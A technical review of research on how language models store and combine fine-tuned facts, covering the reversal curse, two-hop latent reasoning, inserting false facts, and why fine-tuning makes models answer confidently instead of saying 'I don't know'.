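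This makes sense if the models work from the names. When the options are listed, a model can recall each name's description, in the order it was trained on, and compare it with the one in the question. When Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the relevant fact before choosing, most of what they wrote began with a name. This method fails for a model trained with the description first, because it has never learned to go from a name to its description. One such model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". Given his name and three others as options, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and then chose him.

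The same contrast explains why Lampinen and colleagues found scores near zero with four candidate names. They compared the probabilities of the names without showing them in the prompt, and a model's ability to answer a reversed question depends on whether the question includes the name it needs to recall the fact.

### Separate entries for the two directions

Some models, such as Google's well-known BERT (2018), learn by filling in blanks using the text on both sides. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared BERT with Gemma-3 4B, a left-to-right model that they trained on sentences with blanks, each followed by the complete sentence. This format puts the description before the name that Gemma has to predict. The training data also gave many other facts in both orders. BERT answered 86.4% of reversed questions about the fictitious celebrities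 correctly and Gemma 45.0%, while ordinary left-to-right training produced scores near zero.

The blanks helped only if they sometimes covered the subject. When they never did, accuracy fell to 0% for both models. The researchers then compared the internal vectors behind a fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably tell whether the step between two vectors led from a fact to its reverse or to some other fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries, and that masking only adds the missing one. However, the vectors came from the point just before the answer, where the model is about to produce two different names, so some distance is expected. The classifier could also detect only linear patterns.

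Further evidence comes from diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two diffusion models and three left-to-right models on facts in one order only. T-REx is a collection of facts about real entities, and the last column uses real parents and children.

| Model | Type | T-REx, trained order | T-REx, reversed | Parent to child, reversed |
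|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | 92.3% | 81.5% | 48.3% |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 83.0% | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Left to right | 87.3% | 2.8% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Left to right | 89.8% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Left to right | 100.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |

These people and things are real, so some correct answers may come from earlier training. But LLaDA's probability for the right reversed answer rose steadily during fine-tuning, so it did learn from the new sentences. The Qwen3.5 results show that the curse still affects newer models when they answer directly, but Jeon and colleagues limited answers to 32 tokens, too few for extended reasoning. A model that reasons at length could list likely names and recall the facts about each, much as Lin and colleagues' models did with the options.

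Learning to fill the blank in "___ is B" does not obviously prepare a model for "B is ___", because the blank has moved. Jeon and colleagues explain the transfer by splitting the evidence for $A$ into two factors:

$$\text{evidence for } A \text{ from } B = \alpha_{i,j}\, Y_{A,B}$$

Here $Y_{A,B}$ is how strongly the token $B$ supports $A$, regardless of their positions, and $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention from the blank at position $i$ to position $j$. Learning to fill in the first blank increases $Y_{A,B}$, and filling in the second uses the same value. The paper tested this by changing how a one-layer model marks the positions of its tokens. The model scored 11.5% on reversed questions when position was mixed into each token's vector, which ties $Y$ to a place in the sentence. It scored 43.1% and 99.8% with two methods that affect only attention. A left-to-right model scored zero.

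This fits the finding that $Y_{A,B}$ and $Y_{B,A}$ are separate entries. Left-to-right training on "A is B" changes only $Y_{B,A}$, while masked training changes both if the blanks sometimes cover $A$. Order bias, the zero block and the separate entries are then the same problem described at different levels. A transformer stores a link from one item to another, and the training objective determines which links it learns.

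If a model stores the two directions of a fact separately, then after training on the false sentence about Dawkins, it might name Dawkins as the author of *Misery* and still include *Misery* in a list of King's novels. None of these experiments tested this, because none trained a model to contradict a fact it already knew.

### Reversing the text

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept the left-to-right objective but changed the training text. Each passage appears twice, once normally and once with its parts in reverse order. Names stay intact, so a sentence that ends "to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" begins "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to" in the backward version.

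Fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model this way on the fictitious celebrities gave these results on reversed questions:

| Training text | Asked for the name | Asked for the description |
|---|---|---|
| Normal only | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Also reversed, names intact | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| Also reversed, in random chunks of up to 25 tokens | 99.0% | 70.0% |

Reversing the training text works only if the chunks kept in their original order are at least as long as the answer. Reversing word by word helped by only two or three percentage points, because the model then learns each name backwards. Keeping names intact helped the model recall names but not descriptions, which are longer. Even the best versions identified a person in the invented biographies from a birth date alone at most 0.1% of the time. In the reversed text, the name comes after all the other details, so the model associates it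 with all of them together rather than with the birth date alone. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same problem with fixed biographies.

The method also doubles the amount of text to process. Golovneva and colleagues tried it when pretraining a 1.4-billion-parameter model with a fixed amount of compute, so the model trained on half as much distinct text. Its accuracy at naming a given parent's celebrity child rose from 0.9% to 3.6%. Versions trained this way averaged 0.6 to 1.8 points lower on standard tests than a model trained normally with the same amount of compute.

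### Learning from the prompt and learning from training

Lampinen and colleagues compared in-context learning and fine-tuning on the same data. For in-context learning, they put all or a large sample of the training set in the prompt and asked the same test questions. On the fictitious celebrities, Gemini 1.5 Flash answered reversed questions almost perfectly from the prompt, but its accuracy was near zero after fine-tuning. This is probably because the model can find the description in the prompt and copy the name beside it, whichever comes first in the sentence.

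In a second test, the facts compared nonsense things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model had to choose between "less" and "more" when the order was reversed. In-context learning still did better than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin. Nonsense words seem to make a long prompt harder for the model to use, since replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also lowered the in-context scores.

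Fine-tuning did better when the facts formed part of a larger system. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects with their properties, replaced the words with invented ones, and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. A model fine-tuned on these articles answered reversed questions at above-chance rates, though in-context learning still did better. Related facts can help a model infer the answer. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" has some reason to connect eagles with birds, even though it never saw the first sentence reversed. Real facts may therefore be less prone to the reversal curse than isolated sentences about invented celebrities.

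The researchers then used in-context learning to improve fine-tuning. They prompted a model to write out what follows from each training sentence, including its reverse, or from each document together with all the others. Adding these inferences to the fine-tuning data raised accuracy on the reversed celebrity questions to about the in-context level, and on the invented categories it often did better than in-context learning. It also helped with reworded questions and with conclusions that join two facts. All these results come from two sizes of one model family. The scores are based on the probabilities of fixed options, so they do not show how often a model would give the right answer without options to choose from.

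For a developer who wants a model to use new facts, adding the inferences to the training data is probably the most practical remedy, since it needs no new architecture or training objective. It works because the data then includes the missing direction, but it requires generating and training on more text. Once "Richard Dawkins wrote Misery" is among the training sentences, "Which novel did Richard Dawkins write?" only rewords that sentence, so a correct answer no longer shows that the model can reverse a fact.

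## Questions that need a second fact

After fine-tuning on "John Doe lives in Tokyo", a model can sometimes answer that the people in John Doe's city speak Japanese, although no training sentence connected him with that language. The answer combines two facts, or hops. The model learned in fine-tuning that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and in its original training that people in Tokyo speak Japanese. Tokyo, which links the two facts, is called the bridge entity.

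If a model can reason in writing, it can write "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and continue from there, so each step needs only one fact. If it has to answer at once, it must get from John Doe to Tokyo to Japanese in a single pass through its layers, which is much harder. Researchers mostly test models this second way anyway, because it shows what a model can combine from its weights alone.

### Early layers and late layers

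A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, so the model must find the bridge entity in an earlier layer than the one that uses it. The false sentence "Misery was written by Richard Dawkins" can supply either of the two facts:

| | New fact comes first | New fact comes second |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is the citizenship of the author of Misery? | Who wrote the novel in which Annie Wilkes holds a writer captive? |
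| Old fact | Dawkins is British | Annie Wilkes is a character in Misery |
| Bridge entity | Richard Dawkins | Misery |
| Answer if the training sentence were true | British | Richard Dawkins |

Feng and colleagues explain such answers with three groups of components, where a component is one attention head or MLP at one layer and one token. Informative components store the new fact as changes to their weights. Earlier, upstream components turn the prompt into the vector that retrieves this fact. Later, downstream components convert the informative components' output into the answer. In the Tokyo example, upstream components build a representation of "John Doe", informative components convert it to Tokyo, and downstream components convert Tokyo to Japanese.

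They look for the informative components by swapping weights. Let $W_C$ be the weights of component $C$ before fine-tuning and $W'_C$ its weights afterwards. The informative score is

$$I_C = R[W_C \leftarrow W'_C] - R$$

Here $R$ is the log-probability that the original model gives to the right answer of the two-hop question, and $R[W_C \leftarrow W'_C]$ is the same quantity after component $C$ alone has received its fine-tuned weights. If one MLP's new weights raise the log-probability of "Japanese" from −5 to −3.5 (invented numbers), that MLP scores 1.5. Swapping every component in turn would be slow, so Feng and colleagues estimate all the scores from gradients:

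$$I_C \approx \frac{\partial R}{\partial W_C}\,(W'_C - W_C)$$

A component's downstream score is computed using its old weights and the input it would receive in the fine-tuned model. Its upstream score measures how much more its output matters once the later layers have their new weights.

Researchers tested OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers, on two sets of 20 sentences about invented people. In one set, each person lives in a real city, and the test asks which language people in that person's city speak, so the new fact is the first of the two facts needed. In the other, each person is the mayor of a city, and the test asks for the mayor of the city that contains a landmark such as Tower Bridge, so the new fact is the second. The mayor sentences are false because these cities have real mayors, but the real mayors were not among the candidate answers.

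The scores fit the expected order. When the new fact came first, the informative components were mostly early and middle MLPs at the person's name, and late components at the last token supplied the language. When the new fact came second, early and middle MLPs at the landmark's name supplied the city, and late components at the last token held the new mayor's name.

Feng and colleagues then froze some layers during fine-tuning, so that the new fact could only go into the others. The table gives the right answer's mean rank among 20 candidates on the two-hop questions, where 0 is best and guessing gives 9.5:

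| Layers frozen | New fact first | New fact second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

In the first three rows, the models had learned the training sentences perfectly, so direct questions would not have shown a difference between them. A model that learned the Dawkins sentence only in its last eight layers would name Dawkins as the author of *Misery* but would usually fail to give his citizenship.

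Ordinary fine-tuning changes both early and late layers, but not equally. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole model and then reset the first 24 layers to their old weights, the mean rank on the "lives in" sentences themselves went from 0 to 5.10. Resetting the last eight instead left it at 0. So the early layers held most of the new fact, though the late layers can hold it alone when only they are trained.

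### Facts before their consequences

The downstream components already worked before the model was trained on anything about John Doe. Feng and colleagues propose that these components form when pretraining presents a consequence of a fact the model has already learned. The model can then lower its loss by retrieving the fact from its weights and converting it into the consequence, instead of memorising the consequence separately. If the consequence comes before the fact, the weights don't yet contain the fact to retrieve.

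To test this, the researchers invented a new kind of consequence. They assigned each city a random animal, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained OLMo on both kinds of sentence for 80 names, with the facts first, the consequences first, or the two mixed. All three versions learned all the sentences. They then fine-tuned each version on "dax" sentences about 20 new people and tested it on the matching "wug" sentences. The facts-first and mixed versions inferred the animals well, but the consequences-first version did much worse. It still improved slightly, which the proposed mechanism doesn't explain.

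They also checked whether the second half of facts-first training had created a reusable skill. They added the weight change from that half to another copy of the model, which had learned "dax" facts with the cities reassigned at random. The mean rank of the animals that followed from the reassigned facts fell from 9.13 to 1.13, but only to 8.38 when they instead added the weight change from training on the consequences alone. The copy also learned some of the original animals, so the weight change contained memorised answers along with the skill.

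All of this depends on the learning rate, the size of each training step. Most of the results came from a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. At 10⁻⁵, OLMo learned the training sentences just as well but did clearly worse on their consequences. Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 models needed different rates and showed weaker effects, especially when the new fact came second. Feng and colleagues report the rates at which the ability appeared most reliably, so their results show that fine-tuning can produce it. Someone who fine-tunes with ordinary settings may well not see it.

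### Two routes to a trained answer

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, located fine-tuned facts by swapping weights. They ran the original model on a prompt but used the fine-tuned weights only at chosen tokens. Unlike replacing a vector, this keeps everything the model has computed so far. The facts were about which actors star together in a film, and a prompt named one actor and left the model to fill in the other.

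The model reached the answer by two routes. In one, called enrichment, it adds the new information to the first actor's vector while processing the name. In the other, called recall, it retrieves the information at the last token, just before it answers. Using the fine-tuned weights in both places nearly restored the fine-tuned model's performance, while using them everywhere except these two places left accuracy near zero. For some models and sentence types, one route was enough. Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in the older GPT-2 XL and Pythia, and in the two newer models it happened mostly in the last quarter of the layers.

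The results were similar for invented actors, for real actors in invented films, and for real films with the casts shuffled, so models use the same two routes for false facts. Nief and colleagues tested only questions that need one fact. But a model that relies on recall finds the new answer with few layers left to look up anything about it. In the *Misery* example, it could say "Richard Dawkins" and still be unable to look up a second fact about him.

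### When the old answer is still there

Fine-tuning is harder when a false fact must replace one the model already knows, such as who wrote *Misery*, than when the model has no earlier fact to replace, as with John Doe's city. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) studied this harder case in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using false facts about real people and things. After fine-tuning, the models stated the new facts 97 to 100% of the time, but they answered only about 30% of questions correctly when they had to start from the new fact and then use a second one. Before fine-tuning, they answered about half of these questions correctly using their original facts.

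When asked for the head of state of a person's country, a model that had learned the person's new citizenship often named the head of state of the old country. In 25 to 56% of the errors, it gave the new country itself, such as "Japan," instead of that country's head of state. For a model taught that Richard Dawkins wrote Misery, the corresponding mistakes on "What is the citizenship of the author of Misery?" would be "American" and "Richard Dawkins".

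Shi also looked at the vector at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge entity, such as "the author of Misery". At layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, this vector was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 38% of questions after fine-tuning, up from 23% before. So in most cases, the model gave the new answer when asked directly but still represented the old one inside a longer question. Replacing the vector with the one the original model forms when it reads the new entity's name in a neutral sentence raised accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version from 21–28% to about 55%. This suggests the model could still look up the second fact but had been looking it up for the wrong entity.

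The remedy Shi proposes adds a term to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d) - e_t(o) \rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o) \rVert^2}$$

In the running example, $h_t(d)$ is the model's vector at layer $t$ at the end of "the author of Misery", and $e_t(o)$ is the original model's vector at the end of "This is about Richard Dawkins". One training term pulls the first vector towards the second, and another keeps the vectors for other authors where they were. With both terms, accuracy rose to between 62 and 71%, higher than the models had scored with their original facts.

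Plain fine-tuning did much better when the new fact came last, with 81 to 89% correct. This is weaker evidence of combining facts than it looks, because Shi trained a separate set of added weights for each test case and the right answer was the trained answer. A model that repeated that answer to almost any question would also score well. The mayor test avoids this problem because the model had to choose among 20 names it had learned in the same training run.

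### Two new facts

Models do far worse when both facts are new. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on pairs of facts about invented people, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The two facts were always in separate documents, and each came in 30 wordings. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question with its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. The test used 243 other pairs.

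The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly, but their immediate answers to the new two-hop questions were no better than chance. In the two models where the researchers could measure it, the loss on the right answers was about the same as on answers shuffled at random between questions, so a more lenient score would not have helped. The researchers then forced the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, the order the question requires, but the models still failed. Accuracy rose above chance when both facts were in the same training document, perhaps because the model could then connect Russ with Showing directly.

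Balesni and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to the Tokyo one, with a new first fact and an old second one. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of about 20 facts each, the model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly.

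This result helps reconcile the work of Feng and colleagues with the failures. A mean rank of 0 is strong evidence that OLMo linked each person to the right language. Everyone had the same 20 language options, and each language was right for only one person, so a model that ignored the name and always ranked the languages in the same order would average exactly 9.5. But a good rank doesn't show that the model would have given the right answer without the list. When Balesni and colleagues counted actual answers, the model's accuracy was roughly a third of the 65% that its knowledge of the second facts would have allowed.

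The measure is therefore part of the explanation, along with the learning rate and the absence of an old answer. This explanation doesn't cover the failure with two new facts, because the loss showed no partial success there either.

### Practice with the second fact

Balesni and colleagues suspect that models fail because the bridge entity has two roles. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output. To find where Russ's spouse was born, the model must use Hay as the input to another lookup, and the internal vector that serves as an output may not work as an input. This would explain why written reasoning helps, since the model then reads "Hay" as an ordinary word. It doesn't explain why it also helps if the model knew the second fact before fine-tuning.

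Experiments on models trained from scratch suggest a possible reason. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught an eight-layer transformer 40,000 random facts about 2,000 symbols. The training data also contained two-hop combinations for 95% of the facts, while the other 5% appeared only alone. After long training, the model could handle new combinations if their second fact came from the 95%, even when the first did not, but it never learned to handle those whose second fact had appeared only alone.

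The researchers' explanation is that, for a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it to the output, so the upper layers are not trained to look up that fact from an internal vector, as the second hop requires. When the researchers made the model run the same layers twice, so that the second lookup could reuse what the first had learned, accuracy on the failed combinations rose to between 84% and 97%.

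Running the layers twice doesn't always work. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) used far fewer two-hop examples per fact, and their looped and standard transformers answered at most 1.2% of questions whose bridge entity had never been a bridge in training. They then built a looped model that passes the bridge entity to the second run as an ordinary input word. It answered nearly all of these questions when the loss covered only the answers. When the loss covered every token, as in normal language-model training, its accuracy peaked at 78% on average and then declined, although it still recalled both facts.

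Karmim, Martí and colleagues found a similar dependence in ordinary sentences in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026). They added friends and enemies to Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies of invented people and trained GPT-2 models from scratch. Some of the people also appeared in two-hop text, such as a sentence about the birthday of someone's friend. The model answered 97% of one-fact questions about people who never appeared in such text, but only about 1% of two-hop questions about them. Accuracy on new two-hop questions reached 76% for the people who had appeared in it. The researchers tried nine ways of writing the two-hop text, and none helped with the unexposed people. Text that always named the friend didn't help even with the exposed people, probably because the model could then avoid looking up the friend internally.

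These studies suggest why Tokyo works as a bridge. A web-sized training set must contain many sentences that use Tokyo's language without naming Tokyo, and probably some that use Dawkins's nationality without naming Dawkins. Those sentences train the model on the second hop, so fine-tuning only has to supply the first. But Hay is a bridge only in the fine-tuning data.

The mayor result fits this account less well, because the second fact was new and OLMo still achieved a mean rank of 1.80. OLMo is much larger than the models trained from scratch and had been trained on varied natural text, but none of these studies tests which difference matters.

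### Facts in the prompt and facts in memory

Current models often fail to combine facts, even ones they learned in pretraining. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, on questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" The models had reasoning switched off, and the test kept only questions for which the model knew every fact and could not use a shortcut. The models correctly answered 37 to 64% of the questions that needed two facts, and at most 12% of those that needed four or more.

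When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 similar chains, all three models scored 100% on questions that needed two facts and at least 94% on those that needed three. Accuracy also fell with longer chains, to 29% or less with six facts. Having the facts in the prompt probably helps so much because the prompt supplies the bridge entity as a word, and attention can go directly from one statement to the next.

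Putting the facts in the prompt doesn't always make the task easy. Detkov and colleagues also gave the models a random network as a list of connections and asked for a point exactly two steps from a given start. The three models named a correct point in 9 to 40% of cases, though they also had to rule out the start's direct neighbours.

Smaller models can fail on much simpler prompts. Part 4.2 (2025) of *Physics of Language Models*, the series that includes Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, reports on models with up to 8 billion weights, trained on at least a trillion tokens of web text and tested before any chat training. The prompt gave three people's birth years, then said that each person in a second group of three was born in the same year as one of the first three. When asked for the birth year of someone in the second group, the 8-billion-weight transformers scored about 50%, where guessing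 gives 33%. Every smaller model stayed within five points of guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of the larger models' advantage, yet the same models almost always retrieved a directly stated year from a short prompt.

Stronger models are better at combining facts without first writing out their reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested this with questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4, from 2023, correctly answered 9.7% of two-hop questions, which require two facts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of them, and 34% of three-hop questions, when it processed a count from 1 to 300 before answering. Without the count, it scored 46% and 18%. Greenblatt could not fully switch off Gemini's reasoning and notes a small chance that it still did some hidden reasoning.

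Near-zero scores from small models are therefore a poor guide to what large models can do with well-known facts. It is less clear whether large models are also better at combining fine-tuned facts. GPT-4o did no better than an 8-billion-parameter model at combining two new facts, and Greenblatt tested only facts from pretraining.

### When the model may reason first

Balesni and colleagues' models failed completely when they had to answer immediately, but answered most of the same questions correctly when they could write out their reasoning first. Which layers store each fact then matters much less, because the model runs through all its layers again for every word it writes.

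For the citizenship question, a model that first writes "The author of Misery is Richard Dawkins" should easily continue with "who is British". If it writes "Stephen King" instead, sound reasoning leads to "American", and the false fact has no effect on the answer. An answer of "British" after written reasoning shows that the model recalled the trained sentence in a new context. The same answer given immediately is evidence that the model can also use the new fact as an intermediate step without writing it out, provided that "British" has not become more likely for other authors too. This distinction also affects how to interpret the multi-hop tests that researchers apply to edited models.

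## Why the model gives a confident name instead of admitting it does not know

When a fine-tuned model cannot answer a reversed or two-hop question, it usually names someone anyway. "I don't know" would be a better reply, and many chat models give it when asked about someone who does not appear in their training data.

Fine-tuning on facts discourages a model from admitting it does not know. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, give the example of training a model to answer "1987" when asked for John Estes's birth year. If the model has never come across Estes, nothing in its weights connects his name to that year. Training still rewards "1987", so the model most easily learns to answer such questions with a plausible year.

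### What a guess saves

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the occupations of 100 invented people: 50 actors, 30 teachers and 20 chemists. The table gives invented probabilities for the model's answer when it is asked about one person's occupation. In the last column, the model has learned how common each occupation is, but its answers still don't depend on the person's name.

| Answer | Share of training examples | Probability before training | Probability after learning only the shares |
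|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | 50% | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Teacher | 30% | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Chemist | 20% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| "I don't know" | 0% | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Anything else | 0% | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Before training, each right answer costs −ln 0.05 = 3.00. Afterwards the average cost equals the entropy of the answer shares:

$$H = -0.5\ln 0.5 - 0.3\ln 0.3 - 0.2\ln 0.2 = 1.03$$

The loss has fallen by about two thirds, although the model has learned nothing about any of the 100 people. To remove the remaining loss of 1.03, it would have to store 100 separate links between names and occupations.

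The loss also penalises refusals. If the model assigns probability $q$ to "I don't know" and divides the rest in the right proportions, its loss is $H - \ln(1-q)$. Setting $q = 0.60$ would raise the loss from 1.03 to 1.95, so training pushes $q$ towards zero. Because the model is ignoring the name, $q$ also falls for people outside the training set.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) saw this order of learning when they trained small models from scratch on invented biographies similar to Allen-Zhu and Li's. The loss quickly dropped to the entropy of the answers, which they call the "no knowledge baseline", and stayed there for a while before the models began to learn about individuals. This plateau lasted longer when the biographies covered more people.

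A model on the plateau writes "actor" without hedging, but it gives that answer a probability of only 0.50, which matches how often the answer is right. Later, as soon as the models began to learn about individuals, they also began to make overconfident wrong predictions about people they had never seen, though with less confidence than for people in the training data. Learning which answers are common therefore explains why a model gives an answer, but not why it can assign a high probability to a wrong one.

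### Copying the answers to unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that models learn a "blind guess" from the unfamiliar examples in their fine-tuning data and fall back on it when a test question is unfamiliar. The guess is the single distribution over answers that gives the lowest total loss on those examples:

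$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} L(P, a_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer in training example $i$, and $P$ does not depend on the question. In ordinary fine-tuning, the solution is each answer's share of the unfamiliar examples, as in the table's last column.

To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. In one version of the training data, the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, the answers to the unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over all four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C.

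In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues used trivia questions. A model trained only on true answers gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second model, trained with "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions, increasingly gave that reply instead. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but on randomly chosen examples, and it refused familiar and unfamiliar questions at similar rates. So a model learns when to refuse only if the refusals in its training data are for questions it doesn't know the answer to.

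The same logic held for reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. With four options, a random guess earns an average of

$$0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times (-3) = -1.75$$

The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when a refusal lost 3 points, the same as a wrong answer, because guessing was then the better choice. It learned to refuse those questions when a refusal scored 0.

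These experiments used a 2023 model. The researchers also note that their account covers only entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar. So it fits a question about an invented film director better than one about *Misery*, a book the model already has information about.

### Ignoring the name

Training on obscure facts can also spoil answers that the model would otherwise get right. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, showed this using only true facts. They explain the effect with a one-layer transformer that reads a subject and a token standing for the question, such as "occupation?". Each token alone gives every possible answer a score, and the model mixes the two sets of scores:

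$$z(y) = \alpha\, v_s(y) + (1-\alpha)\, v_q(y)$$

Here $v_s(y)$ is the subject's score for answer $y$, $v_q(y)$ is the question's score for it, and $\alpha$ is the share of attention on the subject. Ghosal and colleagues define a fact's salience as $v_s(a)$, the subject's score for the right answer $a$. They prove that salience grows with the number of times the fact appears in pretraining.

In this simplified notation, their result about fine-tuning follows from asking how the log-probability of the trained answer changes with $\alpha$:

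$$\frac{\partial \ln P(a)}{\partial \alpha} = \Big[v_s(a) - \sum_y P(y)\,v_s(y)\Big] - \Big[v_q(a) - \sum_y P(y)\,v_q(y)\Big]$$

The first bracket measures how well the subject singles out the trained answer, and the second measures how well the question does. Training shifts attention towards whichever of the two does this better. For an obscure person the first bracket is small, so attention shifts to the question. Every question of the same kind contains the same question token, so the shift also lowers the attention on all other subjects. Training on well-known facts has the opposite effect.

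A numerical example shows which facts the model gets wrong. Suppose "occupation?" gives "actor" a score of 4. A famous chemist's name gives "chemist" a score of 6, an obscure chemist's name gives "chemist" only 3, and all other scores are zero.

| Attention on the name | Famous: chemist vs actor | Obscure: chemist vs actor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.6 vs 1.6 | 1.8 vs 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 vs 2.0 | 1.5 vs 2.0 |

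When attention on the name falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the model still answers "chemist" for the famous chemist but now answers "actor" for the obscure one. The obscure chemist's name still gives "chemist" the same score, so the fact remains in the weights even though the model's answer is now wrong.

Ghosal and colleagues then tested Llama 2 7B on real questions about countries, sports and occupations. They kept only training questions whose answers were "USA", "soccer" or "actor" and divided them into a more popular and a less popular half, with the same answers in the same proportions. On test questions with other answers, accuracy was 44.5% after training on popular subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones, and the gap was wider on less popular test questions. The model trained on obscure subjects also attended less to the subject's name, as the theory predicts.

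Training on lesser-known facts lowered accuracy by 5 to 10% across three ordinary question sets. On MMLU's history questions, for example, Llama scored 61.4% after training on the more familiar half of the data, 55.6% after training on the less familiar half and 58.8% after training on everything. Leaving out the less familiar half improved the score, even though all the examples were true.

The theory also predicts that a false claim about a famous book should do more to make the model ignore titles than a fact about an invented book, though Ghosal and colleagues did not test this. Suppose *Misery* gives "Stephen King" a score of 6 and "Richard Dawkins" 0, and the model assigns King a probability of 0.9. Training on "King" makes the first bracket 6 − 5.4 = 0.6, but training on "Dawkins" makes it 0 − 5.4 = −5.4. If the question favours no particular author, the false sentence pushes attention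 away from titles much harder than the true one pushes it towards them. The calculation leaves out that real models can also lower their loss by changing what they store about *Misery*.

### Newer evidence on attention

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found similar effects in newer models. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts about roughly 2,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of them, such as where each person studied. In some runs, they replaced all the questions about one attribute with questions about people who had not appeared in the earlier training. Accuracy on that attribute then fell by more than half for the other 1,000 people, who had appeared in it. Even a few unfamiliar examples greatly reduced accuracy if the fine-tuning data contained no familiar ones of the same kind.

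Attention to people's names fell along with accuracy. Dang and colleagues reduced the model's errors by adding a loss term that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their original values. Ending the training with familiar facts also helped. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts. The same data helped less when shuffled.

However, attention is probably not the whole cause. On a set of real-world questions, the added term reduced errors even though attention to the names fell further. Zucchet and colleagues also saw models lose old facts during fine-tuning while their attention patterns stayed stable, and they reproduced the main results in a small network without attention. Their models were small and trained from scratch, but the experiment shows that learning new facts can make a model lose old ones without any change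 in attention.

### Refusals disappear after ten facts

Very little training is enough to stop a chat model from refusing to answer. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on between 1 and 3,000 facts it did not know, then tested it on 21,036 questions with ten prompts each. Some runs also included facts it already knew or paraphrases.

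| Training data | Questions refused | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,189 (15%) | 48,136 |
| 1 new fact | 758 | 48,084 |
| 10 new facts | 0 | 22,804 |
| 50 new facts | 0 | 37,394 |
| 100 new facts | 1 | 49,403 |
| 100 new facts, each with 10 familiar ones | 0 | 59,914 |

After training on ten new facts, the model repeated a few answers far too often. It answered "Alençon", a town in France, 9,393 times, while the original model gave its most frequent answer, "Animalia", 661 times. "Alençon" made up less than 5% of the roughly 210,000 answers, so the model did not give one answer to everything. With more training data, the excessive repetition disappeared but the refusals did not return. The repetition and the loss of refusals therefore seem to have different causes, and a developer who checks only for repeated answers would miss the loss of refusals.

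Some of the lost refusals were replaced by correct answers. After training on ten new facts, the model always correctly answered 111 other questions that it had never answered correctly before, about a fifth of which it had originally refused. But another 409 questions went from always answered correctly to never answered correctly. The training used a high learning rate and ten passes over the data, so a lower rate or fewer passes might preserve more refusals.

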